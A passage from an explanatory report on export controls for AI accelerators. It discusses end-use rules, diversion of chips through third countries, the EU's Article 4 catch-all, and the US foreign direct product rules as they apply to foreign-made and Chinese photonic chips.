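The third buyer is a university that isn't on any list. Its physics department can freely buy the accelerator to study noise in analog circuits. But if the exporter knows the department will also use it to develop a naval radar, § 744.21 applies, because a partly military purpose is enough.

A large university may have hundreds of civilian research groups and a few military ones. BIS doesn't specify how much military work makes the whole institution a military user. A careful exporter would ask which group will use the accelerator and get a written statement of the intended use, or ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

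### Proof and diversion

Outside the Entity List, these rules depend on what the exporter knew, which BIS has to prove. A purchase order that mentions a missile programme would be good evidence. But a cloud company may not know what its customers will train next year, and the chip's maker knows even less about this.

BIS can check how a buyer is using a product after delivery, but only if the buyer, and often its government, cooperates. If either prevents a check, BIS can put the buyer on the Entity List, which restricts future sales but doesn't recover the hardware.

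Diversion has been a problem even for GPUs, whose classification is clear. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described how Chinese AI companies could use advanced chips through data centres in other countries. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the resulting November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around restrictions on physical shipments.

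An accelerator in 3A991.p is easier to divert than a GPU. The exporter usually needs no licence to send it to Singapore or Malaysia, so BIS doesn't review the buyer in advance. Since 2020 exporters have had to file electronic records of many shipments to China. These records help BIS follow direct sales, but a resale from a third country is much harder to trace.

### Hardware designed and made abroad

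The EU has its own catch-all, Article 4 of its dual-use regulation, which applies to items that are not on its control list. An exporter needs authorisation if a national authority tells it that an item may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. Member states can extend this duty to exporters that only have grounds to suspect such a use.

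A German photonics company doesn't have to calculate a TPP under Article 4 of the EU dual-use regulation, but the article has no control specific to use in supercomputers or in training large models. Its military end-use control may not apply to China, because the regulation refers to arms embargoes imposed by formal decisions, and EU leaders announced the one on China in a 1989 political declaration.

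US rules can also apply to the German company's chip. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if certain US technology or software directly produced it, or if it came from a plant with essential equipment that is itself a product of such technology. BIS counts testing equipment as potentially essential. The item must also meet conditions on its type, destination or buyer, which BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* sets out in a table. The main ones for AI hardware are:

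| Rule | Foreign-made items | Does it cover an accelerator outside 3A090? |
|---|---|---|
| National security | items that the US list controls for national security | only if another entry applies, such as 4A004 |
| Advanced computing | 3A090, 4A090 and related entries | no |
| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4 | any item | yes, if a marked organisation is involved |
| Supercomputer | any item | yes, if the system meets the definition |

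The rule BIS wrote for AI chips therefore doesn't help when the chip has no AI classification. The footnote rules are much more useful because they depend on the buyer. BIS attaches these footnotes to certain entries on the Entity List, and in October 2022 it applied footnote 4 to 28 Chinese organisations, according to the Federal Register. If one of them ordered the German accelerator and the plant had the necessary link to US technology, the German company would need a US licence regardless of the chip's TPP.

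Only the supercomputer rule is likely to apply to an unlisted Chinese cloud company, and an analog system may not meet the rule's definition of a supercomputer. If a system does meet it, the rule brings any foreign-made item under the EAR, but § 744.23 requires a licence only for items in certain entries. A photonic accelerator in 3A991.p would need a licence, but a passive glass plate classified as EAR99 would not.

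The controls are hardest to apply to a Chinese chip that never leaves China. Factories with mature processes can make the AX100, the analog chip from the Chinese company Anatrix. The footnote and supercomputer rules can apply to transfers within China, but BIS would have to establish which equipment and software a Chinese factory used, and then enforce a licence requirement on two Chinese companies.

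In May 2025 BIS told companies everywhere that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been designed or made in breach of US export rules, so anyone who used, sold or financed them risked a violation. Morrison Foerster describes this as BIS passing its own knowledge on to industry. This approach works only if BIS has grounds to think someone broke the rules when designing or making the chip. A Chinese photonic processor made on an older domestic line might involve no such breach. BIS could still put its developer on the Entity List, which would restrict the developer's access to US design software and equipment but wouldn't stop it from selling chips it can already make.
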